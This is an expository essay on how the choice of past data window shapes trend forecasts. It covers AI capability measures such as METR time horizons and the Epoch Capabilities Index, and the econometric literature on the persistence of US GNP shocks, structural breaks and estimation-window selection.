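# Choosing historical data windows for forecasting rare discontinuities in AI capabilities and compute

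## How the choice of past data changes a forecast

In trend extrapolation, a forecaster estimates how fast a quantity has grown and assumes that it will keep growing at that rate. The forecaster first has to choose a data window, the stretch of past observations used to estimate the trend. For AI, this choice can change the forecast severalfold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete. In its January 2026 figures, that length doubles about every 196 days if the record starts in 2019, and about every 89 days if it starts in 2024. Over one year, the length would grow by a factor of 3.6 at the slower rate and about 17 at the faster rate.

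When Cotra made the forecasts she revisits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), in January 2026, the best model on record could complete tasks of about five hours. Growth at the 2019–2025 rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but recent growth had perhaps been faster, so she raised her median guess to 24 hours. Growth from the same five hours at the rate since 2024 would have given close to 90 hours after twelve months. Within weeks, Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative. That one measurement could not settle which window was right, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

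### Measures and terms

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators calculate a model's time horizon by estimating how long each task takes a human expert, then fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It uses human hours to measure how hard a task the model can do, and doesn't directly measure how long the model itself works.

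The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a broader measure from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, with more credit for doing well on harder benchmarks. Models from different years can be compared on the index even after the newer ones have reached the top scores on older benchmarks. A third common series tracks an input, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

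Time horizons and training compute grow by multiplication, so forecasters plot them on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line. On a base-2 scale, one unit is one doubling. The trend, or drift, is the average change per unit of time on the logarithmic scale. A jump is a one-off shift in the level of a series, which may then go back to growing at its old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate. A break is any point at which the process behind the series changes, so the term covers both jumps and slope changes. A discontinuity is a rare jump that is large compared with progress at the earlier rate.

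Shocks also differ in how long they last. The permanent component of a shock changes the forecast of the level at every future date, and the transitory component fades. For example, if a laboratory finds a better training method and uses it in all its later models, the gain is permanent. An apparent gain from a faulty scoring script that inflates one model's result disappears at the next measurement.

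The standard model in which every shock is permanent is the random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + d + e(t)

In a random walk with drift, the logarithm of the level changes each period by a constant drift, d, plus a random step that averages zero. Nothing pulls the series back to an earlier path, so a positive random step raises all later levels. The forecast for k periods ahead is today's log level plus k times d. *Notes on the random walk model* (Nau, 2014) contrasts this method with an ordinary regression line. The random-walk forecast starts from the latest observation each time, whereas a regression line passes through the centre of the data and hardly moves when one new point arrives. The regression line suits a series whose departures from trend are temporary.

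### One jump in ten years

Suppose a quantity grows by 0.3 doublings a year in nine years out of ten and by 1.5 doublings in the remaining year. The average is 0.42 doublings a year, but it falls to 0.30 if the unusual year is left out. Over the next ten years, growth at the higher average would produce an eighteenfold increase, compared with an eightfold increase at the lower one. The two forecasts differ by 1.2 doublings, or a factor of about 2.3.

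That gap equals the size of the jump, which is 1.2, the excess of 1.5 over the usual 0.3. Averaged over a ten-year window, the jump adds 0.12 a year to the trend, or 1.2 over a ten-year forecast. A forecaster who leaves the jump in the average is therefore predicting, intentionally or not, one more jump's worth of growth every ten years, while one who removes it is predicting none. In general, a jump of size J in a window of T years adds J × H/T to a forecast H years ahead. If the window covers only the five years around the jump, the average rises to 0.54 and the ten-year forecast includes two jumps' worth of extra growth. If the window covers twenty years, with growth otherwise at 0.3 a year, the forecast includes half a jump's worth.

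Whether the jump belongs in the trend is a separate matter from whether it belongs in the starting level. Say that the unusual year was the latest, year ten, and that the series stood at zero when the decade began. Four readings of that one observation lead to these forecasts for year twenty, all in doublings:

| Reading of the unusual year | Starting level | Growth per year | Level in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
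| Transitory: the excess fades | 3.0 | 0.30 | 6.0 |
| Permanent jump, with no successor | 4.2 | 0.30 | 7.2 |
| Permanent jump, one more per decade on average | 4.2 | 0.42 | 8.4 |
| Slope change: 1.5 is the new rate | 4.2 | 1.50 | 19.2 |

The first three readings give forecasts within a factor of about five of one another. The slope-change reading gives a forecast more than ten doublings above all three. So in a long-range forecast, mistaking a jump for a slope change causes a much larger error than mishandling the jump when computing the average.

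### How the fitting method weights a jump

The figure of 0.42 comes from the simplest estimate of drift, which is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, T. This estimate uses only the two endpoints, so a jump of size J adds J/T wherever it falls in the window. Many published trends instead come from a least-squares line, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the data. The slope of that line also depends on when the jump occurs.

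The effect follows from the formula for the slope. For evenly spaced data, as Kostinski, Ierley and Kostinski (2025), in *Least Squares as Random Walks*, write it out, the least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the observations, and each observation's weight is proportional to its distance from the middle of the window. Early observations count negatively and late ones positively. With many closely spaced observations over T years the sum becomes an integral:

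slope = (12/T³) × ∫ (t − T/2) y(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

Now set the steady trend aside and let y be a pure jump, zero until a fraction f of the window has passed and J from then on. Only the stretch from fT to T contributes. The integral over it comes to J × T²f(1−f)/2, and so the jump adds to the slope

6Jf(1−f)/T

A jump halfway through the window (f = 0.5) adds 1.5 J/T to the slope of the fitted line, 50% more than it adds to the endpoint average. A jump a tenth of the way from either edge adds 0.54 J/T, and a jump at the edge adds nothing. The two methods agree at about f = 0.21 and f = 0.79. The fitted line tilts steeply when the jump is in the middle because the left half of the data is low and the right half is high. A jump near the end raises only the last few points, so it tilts the line less.

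The effect is a little milder with only a handful of yearly readings. In teaching notes on trends in temperature records, Watkins calculates the weight that a least-squares slope puts on each year's change. For five observations, and so four changes, the weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. For 21 observations, the middle changes have five and a half times the weight of the first and last. Applied to the eleven readings in the example above, the same rule gives a trend of 0.35 if the jump came in the first or last year and 0.46 if it came in the fifth or sixth. A forecaster who refits a ten-year line every year would therefore see growth appear to speed up for several years after the jump and then slow down, even though the underlying rate stayed at 0.30.

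The fitted line also starts the forecast from a different point. If the jump came in year ten, the series is at 4.2 doublings that year, but the fitted line is only at 3.4. Extended to year twenty, the line reaches 6.9 doublings, compared with 8.4 from the endpoint method.

Which method is better depends on the kind of noise. Watkins shows that if the yearly changes are independent and equally variable, as in a random walk, the endpoint method gives the most precise estimate because it weights them equally. The least-squares slope is still right on average, but its efficiency falls towards about 83% as the series lengthens. If the noise instead consists of separate measurement errors around a true straight line, least squares is better, because the endpoint method depends entirely on two readings and their errors. AI series probably have both kinds of noise, because new methods carry over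 into later models and each model's score has its own measurement error.

### Long windows and short ones

A long window helps because chance ups and downs average out. In Nau's example, the S&P 500 index of American shares rose by about 0.57% a month on average from 1950 to mid-2009. A typical month differed from that average by 4.2 percentage points, so it takes a very long record to estimate the average rise. A forecaster who used only the ten years from late 1999, the height of the dot-com bubble, would have predicted a decline. In such cases Nau advises using other information, here that investors would be unlikely to hold shares they expected to fall.

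A short record can also exaggerate growth. Where shocks persist, a series can climb for a long time by luck alone, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Trend Determination* warns that analysts can mistake such a climb for a trend. The danger grows when the analyst picks the starting date by looking at the curve. Watkins notes that the endpoint average is unbiased only if nobody chose the interval for its trend. A forecaster who starts the window where growth seems to pick up needs a reason for that date besides the growth itself, such as a known change in how developers train their models.

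Long windows can mix regimes, which are periods in which different processes drove the series. If a series grew at 0.3 doublings a year for ten years and at 0.6 for the next ten, the full window gives an average of 0.45, which matches neither period. If the new regime lasts, a ten-year forecast at 0.45 will be too low by 1.5 doublings, or a factor of 2.8. Dropping the older half of the data removes that bias but leaves half as many observations to average over. The best window length depends on how noisy the series is and how much its growth rate changed, and the size of that change is usually what the forecaster is trying to find out.

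A claim that growth has sped up compares a recent window with a baseline window, and either can be unrepresentative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that progress at Anthropic since October 2025, measured on the company's own capability index, was 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the measured acceleration is a return to the normal rate.

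The window affects the width of a forecast as well as its centre. Nau forecasts the dollar–euro exchange rate four weeks ahead from August 2009. With volatility estimated from ten years of data, the 95% interval runs from 1.350 to 1.486 dollars. With data from January 2008 onwards, which include the financial crisis, it runs from 1.306 to 1.530, around the same central figure. Even a long window may leave the interval too narrow if the model assumes normally distributed steps. In Nau's 714-month record of the share index, one monthly fall exceeded five standard deviations, in October 1987, and another exceeded four, in October 2008. Under a normal distribution, a fall as large as the first would be expected less than once in a million months.

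### Telling a jump from a slope change

Jumps and slope changes call for very different forecasts, but they can look alike for some time after the event. Suppose two series are identical until some date, growing at 0.3 doublings a year. Over the next year the first jumps by an extra 1.2 doublings, then returns to its old rate. The second grows at 0.9 doublings a year from that date on. After one year the first has grown by 1.5 doublings and the second by 0.9. After two years both have grown by 1.8, and after three the second leads by 0.6. The yearly readings over those three years never differ by more than 0.6 doublings, a factor of about 1.5. Ten years after the two series meet, they differ by six doublings, a factor of 64.

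Measurement error in AI series can easily hide a gap of 0.6 doublings. METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes, or 2.1 doublings. Some of that error comes from the choice of tasks, which all the models share, so comparisons between models should be more reliable than the interval suggests. But the newest models, whose scores would distinguish the two patterns, are also the hardest to measure. METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds in the rest of its title that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

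A record can also start too late for a forecaster to detect a change in trend. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures and found none on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test. But it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it had little statistical power to detect a break. A year of noisy scores gives only a rough estimate of the old growth rate, and quite different new rates can be consistent with that estimate. Failing to detect a break in such a short record is therefore weak evidence that the trend stayed constant.

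Statistical tests for breaks also have to assume what shape the change takes. The method Epoch AI built for its benchmark data looks for a single date at which growth speeds up, though its developers acknowledge that real accelerations might be more continuous. If growth speeds up a little with each generation of models, there is no such date, and the date the method returns will depend partly on where the data begin and end.

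## US output and the Great Depression: how one large shock changes the measured permanent component

In the 1980s, economists disagreed about how much of a fall in US output is permanent, and their estimates depended heavily on how far back the data went. They measured output as real gross national product (GNP), the inflation-adjusted value of what a country's residents produce. In *Are Output Fluctuations Transitory?*, Campbell and Mankiw (1987) asked how much a forecaster should lower the GNP forecast for five or ten years ahead if GNP comes in 1% lower than its history implied.

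If output is trend-stationary, it returns to a fixed growth line, so an unexpected 1% fall doesn't change the distant forecast. If output follows a random walk with drift, the same fall lowers the forecast by 1% at every future date. Suppose output normally grows by 3% a year and a recession leaves it 5% below its old path. A forecaster who expects a full return within five years predicts growth of about 4% a year, while one who assumes a random walk predicts 3%.

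### From a yes-or-no test to a measure

Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, challenged the conventional view of the 1970s that output returns to trend. They tested 14 annual series, each covering 60 to 120 years, for a unit root, which means that some fraction of each shock is permanent. They could not reject a unit root for 13 of the series.

Failing to reject a unit root does not establish that there is one, and even if there were, forecasters would still need to know what fraction of a shock lasts. Campbell and Mankiw show why with a simple model in which growth equals the drift, plus this period's shock, minus a fraction θ of the previous period's shock. A 1% shock raises the level by 1% at first and by (1 − θ)% from the next period on. If θ is 0.9, the series has a unit root, but 90% of every shock disappears after one period.

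Beveridge and Nelson had supplied a definition that fits this purpose in 1981. In the notation of Cochrane and Sbordone (1988), in *Multivariate Estimates of the Permanent Components of GNP and Stock Prices*, the permanent component z of a series y, with average growth μ per period, is

z(t) = limit of [ forecast at t of y(t+k) − kμ ] as k grows

The forecaster takes the best forecast for a very distant date and subtracts the normal growth expected between now and then. The result, z, is the level the series is heading toward, with the drift removed. The rest of the current level, y minus z, is transitory.

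Analysts usually begin work on a growing series by fitting a trend line and studying the deviations from it. Doing so assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that shocks fade, because deviations from a fitted line must average zero. Campbell and Mankiw cite a simulation with 100 observations of a pure random walk, in which shocks are permanent. After detrending, the median estimate was that 91% of a deviation survives from one quarter to the next. An analyst using that estimate would wrongly conclude that only about 2% of a shock remains after 40 quarters, or ten years (0.91^40 ≈ 0.02).

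### Postwar quarters

Campbell and Mankiw modelled the growth rate of quarterly GNP from 1947 to 1985 instead of fitting a trend line. In their models, growth in one quarter depends on growth and shocks in up to three earlier quarters. The simplest useful version has one coefficient, which they estimated at 0.363. After a surprise fall of 1%, it predicts that growth will be 0.363 percentage points below normal in the next quarter, 0.132 points below in the one after, and so on. Including the initial fall, the losses add up to 1/(1 − 0.363), or 1.57%, so the long-run forecast falls by more than output has fallen so far.

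In twelve of their fifteen models of this kind, the long-run effect of a 1% shock was between about 1.3% and 1.8%. The other three, all among the more complicated, implied that shocks fade slowly but completely, with about half of a shock remaining after five years. Their margins of error were so wide that Campbell and Mankiw thought they could not reject a return to trend after twenty years. To check the method, they ran one of the models on 20 artificial series built to return to trend, and it gave a long-run effect above 1% only once.

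### Cochrane's variance ratio

Cochrane (1988), in *How Big is the Random Walk in GNP?*, measured persistence without a model of quarterly growth. He compared how much output varies over long spans with how much it varies over one year:

V(k) = variance of k-year changes / (k × variance of one-year changes)

The variance ratio V(k) is the variance of changes in log output over all k-year spans, including overlapping ones, divided by k times the variance of one-year changes. In a random walk, the variances of the yearly shocks add up, so twenty-year changes have twenty times the variance of one-year changes, and V(20) equals 1. In a trend-stationary series, output stays near its trend line, so the variance of long changes stops growing and the ratio falls towards zero as k increases. If a series has both permanent and temporary movements, the ratio settles at the variance of yearly changes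 in the permanent component divided by the variance of yearly growth.

We can also use the ratio, V, to calculate the long-run effect of a 1% shock. In percent, this effect is the square root of V/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in growth that past data can predict. When R² is close to zero, a ratio of 0.30 means that a 1% fall lowers the distant forecast by about 0.55%.

This approach is useful because it picks up slow reversion. In the limit, V equals 1 plus twice the sum of the correlations between growth in one year and growth in each later year. Suppose growth has a correlation of −0.03 with growth in each of the next ten years and none after that. The ratio then falls from 1 to 0.4. With 115 years of data, the standard error on a single correlation is about 0.09, so an analyst could not distinguish any one of them from zero and would probably leave them all out of a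 model. Cochrane explains the disagreement similarly. Analysts fit short models to predict one period ahead, and such models can describe long-run behaviour badly.

### What the longer sample changed and what the method changed

Cochrane found little long-term persistence in GNP, using annual data per person from 1869 on. His work differed from the postwar estimates in both sample and method. Campbell and Mankiw helpfully ran both methods on both records:

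| Data | Method | Long-run effect of a 1% shock |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 1947–1985 | One-coefficient growth model | 1.57% |
| Quarterly, 1947–1985 | Variance ratio, ten-year changes | 1.01% |
| Annual, 1869–1984 | One-coefficient growth model | 1.16% |
| Annual, 1869–1984 | Best-fitting growth model | 0.14% |
| Annual, 1869–1984 | Variance ratio, ten-year changes | 0.77% |
| Annual, 1869–1984 | Variance ratio, twenty-year changes | 0.56% |

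Part of the gap between 1.57% and the annual figures comes from using quarterly rather than annual data. Campbell and Mankiw could not reject a plain random walk, for which the effect is exactly 1%, when they used annual data for the postwar years alone. A surprise measured over a whole year already includes much of the follow-on loss that a quarterly model adds later.

Adding eight decades of older data barely changes that 1% if the analyst keeps the simplest model, which gives 1.16%. Switching to the variance ratio on postwar data alone also leaves the estimate close to 1%. The low figures appear only when the analyst uses both the older data and a method that can detect slow reversion. On the long record, the best-fitting model beats the simplest ones by a clear statistical margin, which is a reason to prefer the low estimate.

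Campbell and Mankiw traced most of the effect to the years before 1929. With ten-year changes, the variance ratio is 0.29 for 1869–1929 and 0.71 for 1930–1984. They distrusted the early figures because Christina Romer had recently challenged the standard GNP estimates for that period. DeLong and Summers (1988), in *On the Existence and Interpretation of the "Unit Root" in U.S. GNP*, repeated the exercise with Romer's revised estimates and still rejected a random walk for output per person over the century. They found strong persistence only after the Second World War, so faulty early data cannot be the whole explanation. The later half of the record, which contains most of the Depression, the recovery and the war, also looks much less like a random walk over longer spans, with a ratio of 0.25 for twenty-year changes.

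### How one depression moves the ratio

A hypothetical century shows how much a single episode can matter. Output follows a random walk with ordinary yearly shocks of about 2%, so their variance is 4. The true ratio is 1. In year 50, output falls by an extra 20%.

If the economy never recovers the loss, the variance of yearly changes roughly doubles, to 8. The variance of twenty-year changes, divided by 20, also rises to nearly 8, because a fifth to a quarter of the twenty-year spans include the fall, so the ratio of the two stays close to 1.

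If the economy regains the whole 20% in year 55, the fall and the recovery together raise the variance of yearly changes to 12. Most twenty-year spans that include the fall also include the recovery, and the two cancel. Only the ten spans that start or end during the slump are affected, so the long-span figure rises to just 6.5 or so. The ratio drops to 0.54, and to 0.47 for forty-year changes.

Every ordinary shock in this example is fully permanent. An analyst with the full century of data would still find that about half the variance of growth is transitory, while an analyst with only the last forty years would find that output follows a random walk. Both would be right about their own samples. The shorter sample is better for forecasting the effect of the next ordinary shock, while the longer one is better for forecasting the aftermath of another depression, although it includes only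 one such case.

This is a possible but unproven explanation of the American figures. It does show that both methods assume big and small shocks persist to the same degree. If they don't, the measured persistence is an average that mostly reflects the largest shocks. Variances depend on squares, so one fall of 20% counts as much as a hundred falls of 2%.

### Treating 1929 and 1973 as breaks

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, dropped that assumption and separated the large shocks from the noise. His test compares two descriptions of a series, one in which it has a unit root and one in which it returns to a trend. Both allow a single change in the level or slope of the trend. He allowed a drop in level at the crash of 1929 for the Nelson–Plosser series, and a change in slope after the oil shock of 1973 for postwar quarterly GNP.

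He did this because an ignored break makes a trend-stationary series look like a random walk. Suppose a series follows its trend exactly for 60 years, but the trend drops by 20% at the midpoint. A least-squares line through the whole period has a lower slope than the true trend, so the series lies above the line for the twenty years before the drop and below it for the twenty years after. These long deviations look like permanent shocks. Perron showed that standard tests cannot reject a unit root in such a series even with unlimited data.

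With the breaks included, he rejected the unit root for most of the series. He concluded that only the crash and the oil shock had lasting effects and that other fluctuations in output are temporary. On this view, a forecaster in 1988 should have ignored growth before 1973 when estimating the slope, and should have expected any ordinary recession to reverse.

The conclusion depends on how the break dates were chosen. Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock, and the Unit-Root Hypothesis*, objected that Perron treated 1929 and 1973 as if he had known them independently of the data. Anyone who picks those years has seen what happened to output afterwards. Searching across dates for a break raises the risk of finding one by chance. If an analyst tried 20 unrelated dates, each with a 5% risk of a false finding, the risk of at least one would be 64%.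 Tests at neighbouring dates overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

Zivot and Andrews therefore estimated the break date from the data. They ran the test at each possible break, kept the result least favourable to the unit root, and compared it with a stricter threshold to account for the search. The evidence against a unit root was weaker than Perron had reported for many of the series, but stronger for several. When two break dates are estimated from the data, the evidence against a unit root falls between Perron's results and those of Zivot and Andrews.

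Their objection weakens Perron's statistical case but doesn't show that output follows a random walk, because a stricter test also misses more real breaks. Evidence from Campbell and Mankiw also counts against his account of the postwar years. When they ended their sample in 1972, before the oil shock, they still found long-run effects above 1%, so a slope change in 1973 cannot have produced all of the measured persistence. But that sample covers only 26 years, and the estimates come from the kind of short model that can miss slow reversion.

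Even if Perron's dates are right, making the crash part of the trend means that his model assigns no probability to another one. This is the "permanent jump, with no successor" from the earlier example. If breaks can recur, the model's forecast intervals are too narrow.

### Rare permanent shocks

In 1991, Nathan Balke and Thomas Fomby proposed a model between the trend-stationary model, in which the trend is fixed, and the random walk, in which it changes every period. In their model, permanent shocks occur at random but infrequently, and the series fluctuates around its current trend between shocks. A break like Perron's is then one draw from a random process that will produce more breaks.

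Suppose a permanent shock has a 2% chance of arriving each year and a typical size of 20%, up or down, while ordinary shocks of about 2% fade completely. How much a forecaster should revise the long-run forecast after a surprise fall in output then depends on the size of the fall, so no single persistence figure fits every case. After a fall of 1%, the chance that a permanent shock caused it is about 0.2%, and the long-run forecast should hardly change. After a fall of 7%, the chance is a little under one half. After a fall of 10%, it is above 99%, and the forecaster should lower the long-run path by nearly the full amount.

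The American evidence doesn't neatly fit the idea that only rare, large shocks last. If that were true, output in the postwar decades should show strong reversion, but most estimates show the opposite. The century-long estimates suggest that much of the movement in the more turbulent years did reverse. A forecaster who accepts that permanent shocks are rare still has to judge whether a particular large shock is permanent.

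In the model, a permanent shock has a 2% chance of occurring each year, so a 39-year record has a 45% chance of containing none. An analyst with a record that has no permanent shock would see only shocks that fade, measure a variance ratio near zero over long spans, and conclude that output always returns to the same trend line. The analyst's forecast intervals would hardly widen at longer horizons. But the next 50 years would have a 64% chance of at least one permanent shock, and these shocks alone would give the level of output at the end of that period a standard deviation of about 20%.

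The central forecast is still correct if upward and downward shocks are equally likely, but it is too high if most shocks are falls. If all of them are falls, it is too high by an average of 20% over 50 years. Economists have used the similar possibility of rare economic disasters to explain share and bond prices. Refining the variance ratio cannot reveal a shock that never happened in the sample, so forecasters have to estimate its probability from other evidence, such as older data or data from other countries.

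### Too few long periods

Even with a depression in the sample, the margins of error are large. Cochrane and Sbordone attribute this to the small number of long spans that don't overlap. The annual record from 1869 to 1984 contains five separate twenty-year changes, while the postwar record up to 1985 contains one, with 19 years left over. Overlapping spans add some precision, but they share most of their shocks, so a hundred of them provide far less information than a hundred independent observations.

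For a variance ratio based on k-year changes in a record of T years, the standard approximation for the standard error, as a fraction of the estimate, is

√(4k / 3T)

With twenty-year changes and 115 years of data, this fraction is 48%. To reduce it to 10%, a forecaster would need almost 2,700 years of output data from an unchanging process. Quarterly data don't help, because k and T both quadruple and the fraction stays the same. The estimate for ten-year changes in postwar quarterly GNP was 0.88 with a standard error of 0.52, so a range of two standard errors on either side runs from below zero to 1.9, which is compatible with both complete reversion and a random walk.

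Shorter spans would give more precise figures, but they would mix temporary movements that have not yet faded into the estimate of the permanent component. Longer spans reduce that error but leave fewer observations. Cochrane and Sbordone note that when the span k reaches half the record, the calculation amounts to a variance based on two data points. The ratio is also biased downwards in short records. For a true random walk, it averages about (T − k)/T, which is 0.83 for twenty-year changes in the annual record. Cochrane's estimate of 0.30 is well below that, so the bias accounts for only a small part of his finding.

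Formal tests are limited by the same shortage of data. Cochrane (1991) points out in *A critique of the application of unit root tests* that the random-walk part of a series can be arbitrarily small. Any trend-stationary process therefore has a unit-root counterpart that behaves almost identically over a finite sample, and no test can reliably distinguish the two. Their forecasts may still differ greatly far enough ahead.

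More series can help if they contain new information. Cochrane and Sbordone used consumption, which tends to keep pace with GNP in the long run and so should share its permanent component. Consumption also has few temporary swings, which makes the permanent component easier to isolate. They estimated that component's variance at about half of what GNP alone had given, though the standard errors hardly shrank. Campbell and Mankiw (1988), in *International Evidence on the Persistence of Economic Fluctuations*, used postwar data from seven countries and found a long-run effect well over 1% in six of them. Those economies went through many of the same booms and recessions, however, so their histories are not independent. From 1871 to 1985, the United States was the only one of nine OECD countries with the stable long-run growth that Cochrane had found, which is a reason not to treat the American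 recovery from the Depression as the normal outcome.

AI records are much shorter. METR's series starts in 2019 and contains three non-overlapping two-year changes and a single five-year change. Frequent model releases make the recent growth rate easier to estimate, but they add almost no evidence about whether a jump in capability still raises the level five years later.

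## How much old data to keep: economic and technology forecasts

When growth seems to have changed at some date, discarding all the earlier data can make a forecast worse, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. If the change was small or recent, the precision gained from the older observations can outweigh the bias they introduce.

### When old data help

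In the simplest case, a forecaster wants to estimate an average, such as the average yearly growth of a series on a logarithmic scale. Each observation equals the true average plus independent noise with variance s². The true average shifts by d at a break, with n1 observations before the break and n2 after it.

The mean of the new observations has no bias, and its variance is s²/n2. If the forecaster averages everything, a share n1/(n1+n2) of the observations comes from the old regime, so the estimate is off by d × n1/(n1+n2). In return, the variance falls to s²/(n1+n2). The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

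(d × n1/(n1+n2))² + s²/(n1+n2)

With four old observations, four new ones and s = 1, using only the new observations gives an error of 0.25. If d is 0.5, keeping the old ones adds a squared bias of 0.0625 but cuts the variance to 0.125, for a total error of about 0.19. If d is 1, the squared bias is 0.25 and the total error rises to 0.375.

Rearranging the formula shows that keeping all the old data reduces the error whenever

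d² < s² × (1/n1 + 1/n2)

The right-hand side is the variance of the measured difference between the old and new averages. Old data therefore help as long as the true shift is less than one standard error of that difference, which is 0.71 in the example. Conventional tests often miss shifts large enough to make old data harmful. A test at the 5% level would miss a shift of 1.5 standard errors about two times in three.

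As new data arrive, smaller changes in growth are enough to justify dropping the old data. If growth was 0.3 doublings a year for ten years and then rose to 0.6, with yearly noise of 0.5, including the ten old years would improve the estimate of the new growth rate for the first three years after the change and worsen it from the fourth.

A forecaster can also keep only some of the old data. Setting the derivative of the error with respect to n1 to zero gives the best share of old observations in the window, s²/(2 × n2 × d²), provided this is below one. With d = 0.5 the best share is one half, so four is the best number of old observations to keep. With d = 1 the best share is one eighth, and keeping a single old observation reduces the error slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24.

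Pesaran and Timmermann derived similar results for regression models. More old data are worth keeping if the break is small, if few observations have come in since, or if the noise increased at the break. Noisy old data can make a forecast less accurate even when the average hasn't shifted. If the four old observations have a standard deviation of 2 and the four new ones have a standard deviation of 1, an equal-weighted average of all eight has a mean squared error of 0.31, compared with 0.25 for the new ones alone. Their earlier working paper, *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window* (1999), found that allowing for breaks when choosing the window could improve forecasts of US stock returns.

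This trade-off applies to slope changes. A jump affects only one growth figure, so d is zero and earlier growth rates are still good evidence about the trend.

### Choosing a window when the break is unknown

In practice, forecasters rarely know when a break happened or how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann proposed five ways to proceed:

- Post-break window: estimate the date of the break with a statistical test and use only later data.
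- Trade-off: also estimate the size of the shift and any change in the noise, then calculate how much old data to include.
- Cross-validation: set aside the latest part of the record, try each possible starting date, and choose the one that would have forecast that part best.
- Weighted average: make a forecast from each starting date and give more weight to starting dates that would have produced smaller recent errors.
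- Simple average: make a forecast from each starting date and weight them all equally.

Cross-validation and both kinds of averaging can work without an estimate of the break date. Averaging over windows gives older data progressively less weight, because the latest observation is in every window and the oldest is only in the longest one. With eight observations and windows of every length from one to eight, the latest observation gets 34% of the total weight and the oldest gets less than 2%. Forecasters can also down-weight old data directly with exponential weighting, which makes each observation count a fixed percentage less than the one after it.

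The example with four old and four new observations shows what these methods offer. The entries are expected squared errors for different shifts d, with s = 1:

| Estimate | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight observations | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| Four new observations only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Simple average over all windows | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
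| Exponential weights, 20% less per step | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

Averaging forecasts over several windows is somewhat less precise if nothing has changed, but it avoids most of the error that old data would cause after a large shift. Using only the four new observations works better than averaging after a large shift, but the forecaster has to know when the shift happened.

### How the methods compare in simulations

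Pesaran and Timmermann tested their methods on artificial series in which each value depended on the previous value and on one other variable. They ran 5,000 simulations of each case. The results below are for series of 100 observations, with the break, if there is one, halfway through. Each entry is the method's mean squared forecast error divided by that of a model that uses all the data, so a figure below 1 is an improvement. The effect of the other variable rises from 1 to 1.5 in the small break and from 1 to 2 in the large break. In the last column, the only change is that the standard deviation of the noise quadruples.

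| Method | No break | Small break | Large break | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-break window | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| Trade-off | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Cross-validation | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| Weighted average | 1.01 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.02 |
| Simple average | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 1.04 |

Discarding the data from before a large break works well because large breaks are easy to date. Small breaks are hard to date, and methods that don't try to date them did slightly better. When a small break came after observation 25, the average estimate of its date was observation 16. The test also fails to detect a change that affects only the noise, and in that case keeping all the data would have worked best.

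The trade-off method follows the theory most closely, but it was usually a little worse than discarding the old data. It needs estimates of both the date and the size of the break, and errors in these estimates affect the choice of window. Even when Pesaran and Timmermann supplied the true date, the method did not beat the post-break window for breaks in the coefficients.

Cross-validation performs poorly when a break comes late in the sample. Pesaran and Timmermann set aside the last 25 of the 100 observations for testing and required at least ten more for fitting, so no window could start after observation 65. When a large break came after observation 75, cross-validation had a relative error of 0.56, compared with 0.40 for the post-break window.

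### Recent breaks in economic data

Standard tests cannfind very recent breaks because they typically need 5% to 15% of the record to come after the break. *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) therefore examines monitoring, in which the forecaster repeatedly runs a test designed for real-time use. Once the test signals a break, the forecaster gradually moves from a model that uses the full record to one that uses only data from after the break. The paper compares monitoring with methods that don't try to detect breaks.

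In their simulations with a single break, monitoring was safe but improved forecasts only a little. When the average level of a series moved by the largest amount they tried, monitoring reduced the typical forecast error (the root mean squared error) by up to 18%, compared with 27% for averaging over windows and 42% for using only the last 20 observations. When nothing had changed, the short window raised the error by 9% and averaging raised it by 1%.

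Fast exponential weighting was riskier still. It matched the 42% reduction in error after the largest shift but raised the error by about 25% when there was no break, because it discards most of a long record. If weights fall by a fraction λ at each step, the weighted mean of a long series is as precise as a plain mean of (2 − λ)/λ observations. That is 39 observations for λ = 0.05, nine for λ = 0.2, and fewer than six for λ = 0.3, however many decades of data are available. Eklund and colleagues' fast version averaged forecasts with λ set at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

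The next comparison used 94 British and 97 American economic series. Tests on the full records found breaks in 33 of the British series but six of the American ones. In the British data, averaging over windows reduced the typical error by 8% in 1992–1999 and 10% in 2000–2008, while monitoring reduced it by 2% to 3%. In the American data, averaging raised the error by 3% in 1975–1986 and reduced it by 1% and 5% in the two later periods. Fast exponential weighting made the American forecasts worse on average in all three periods, and for one series its error was almost 16 times that of the full-record model.

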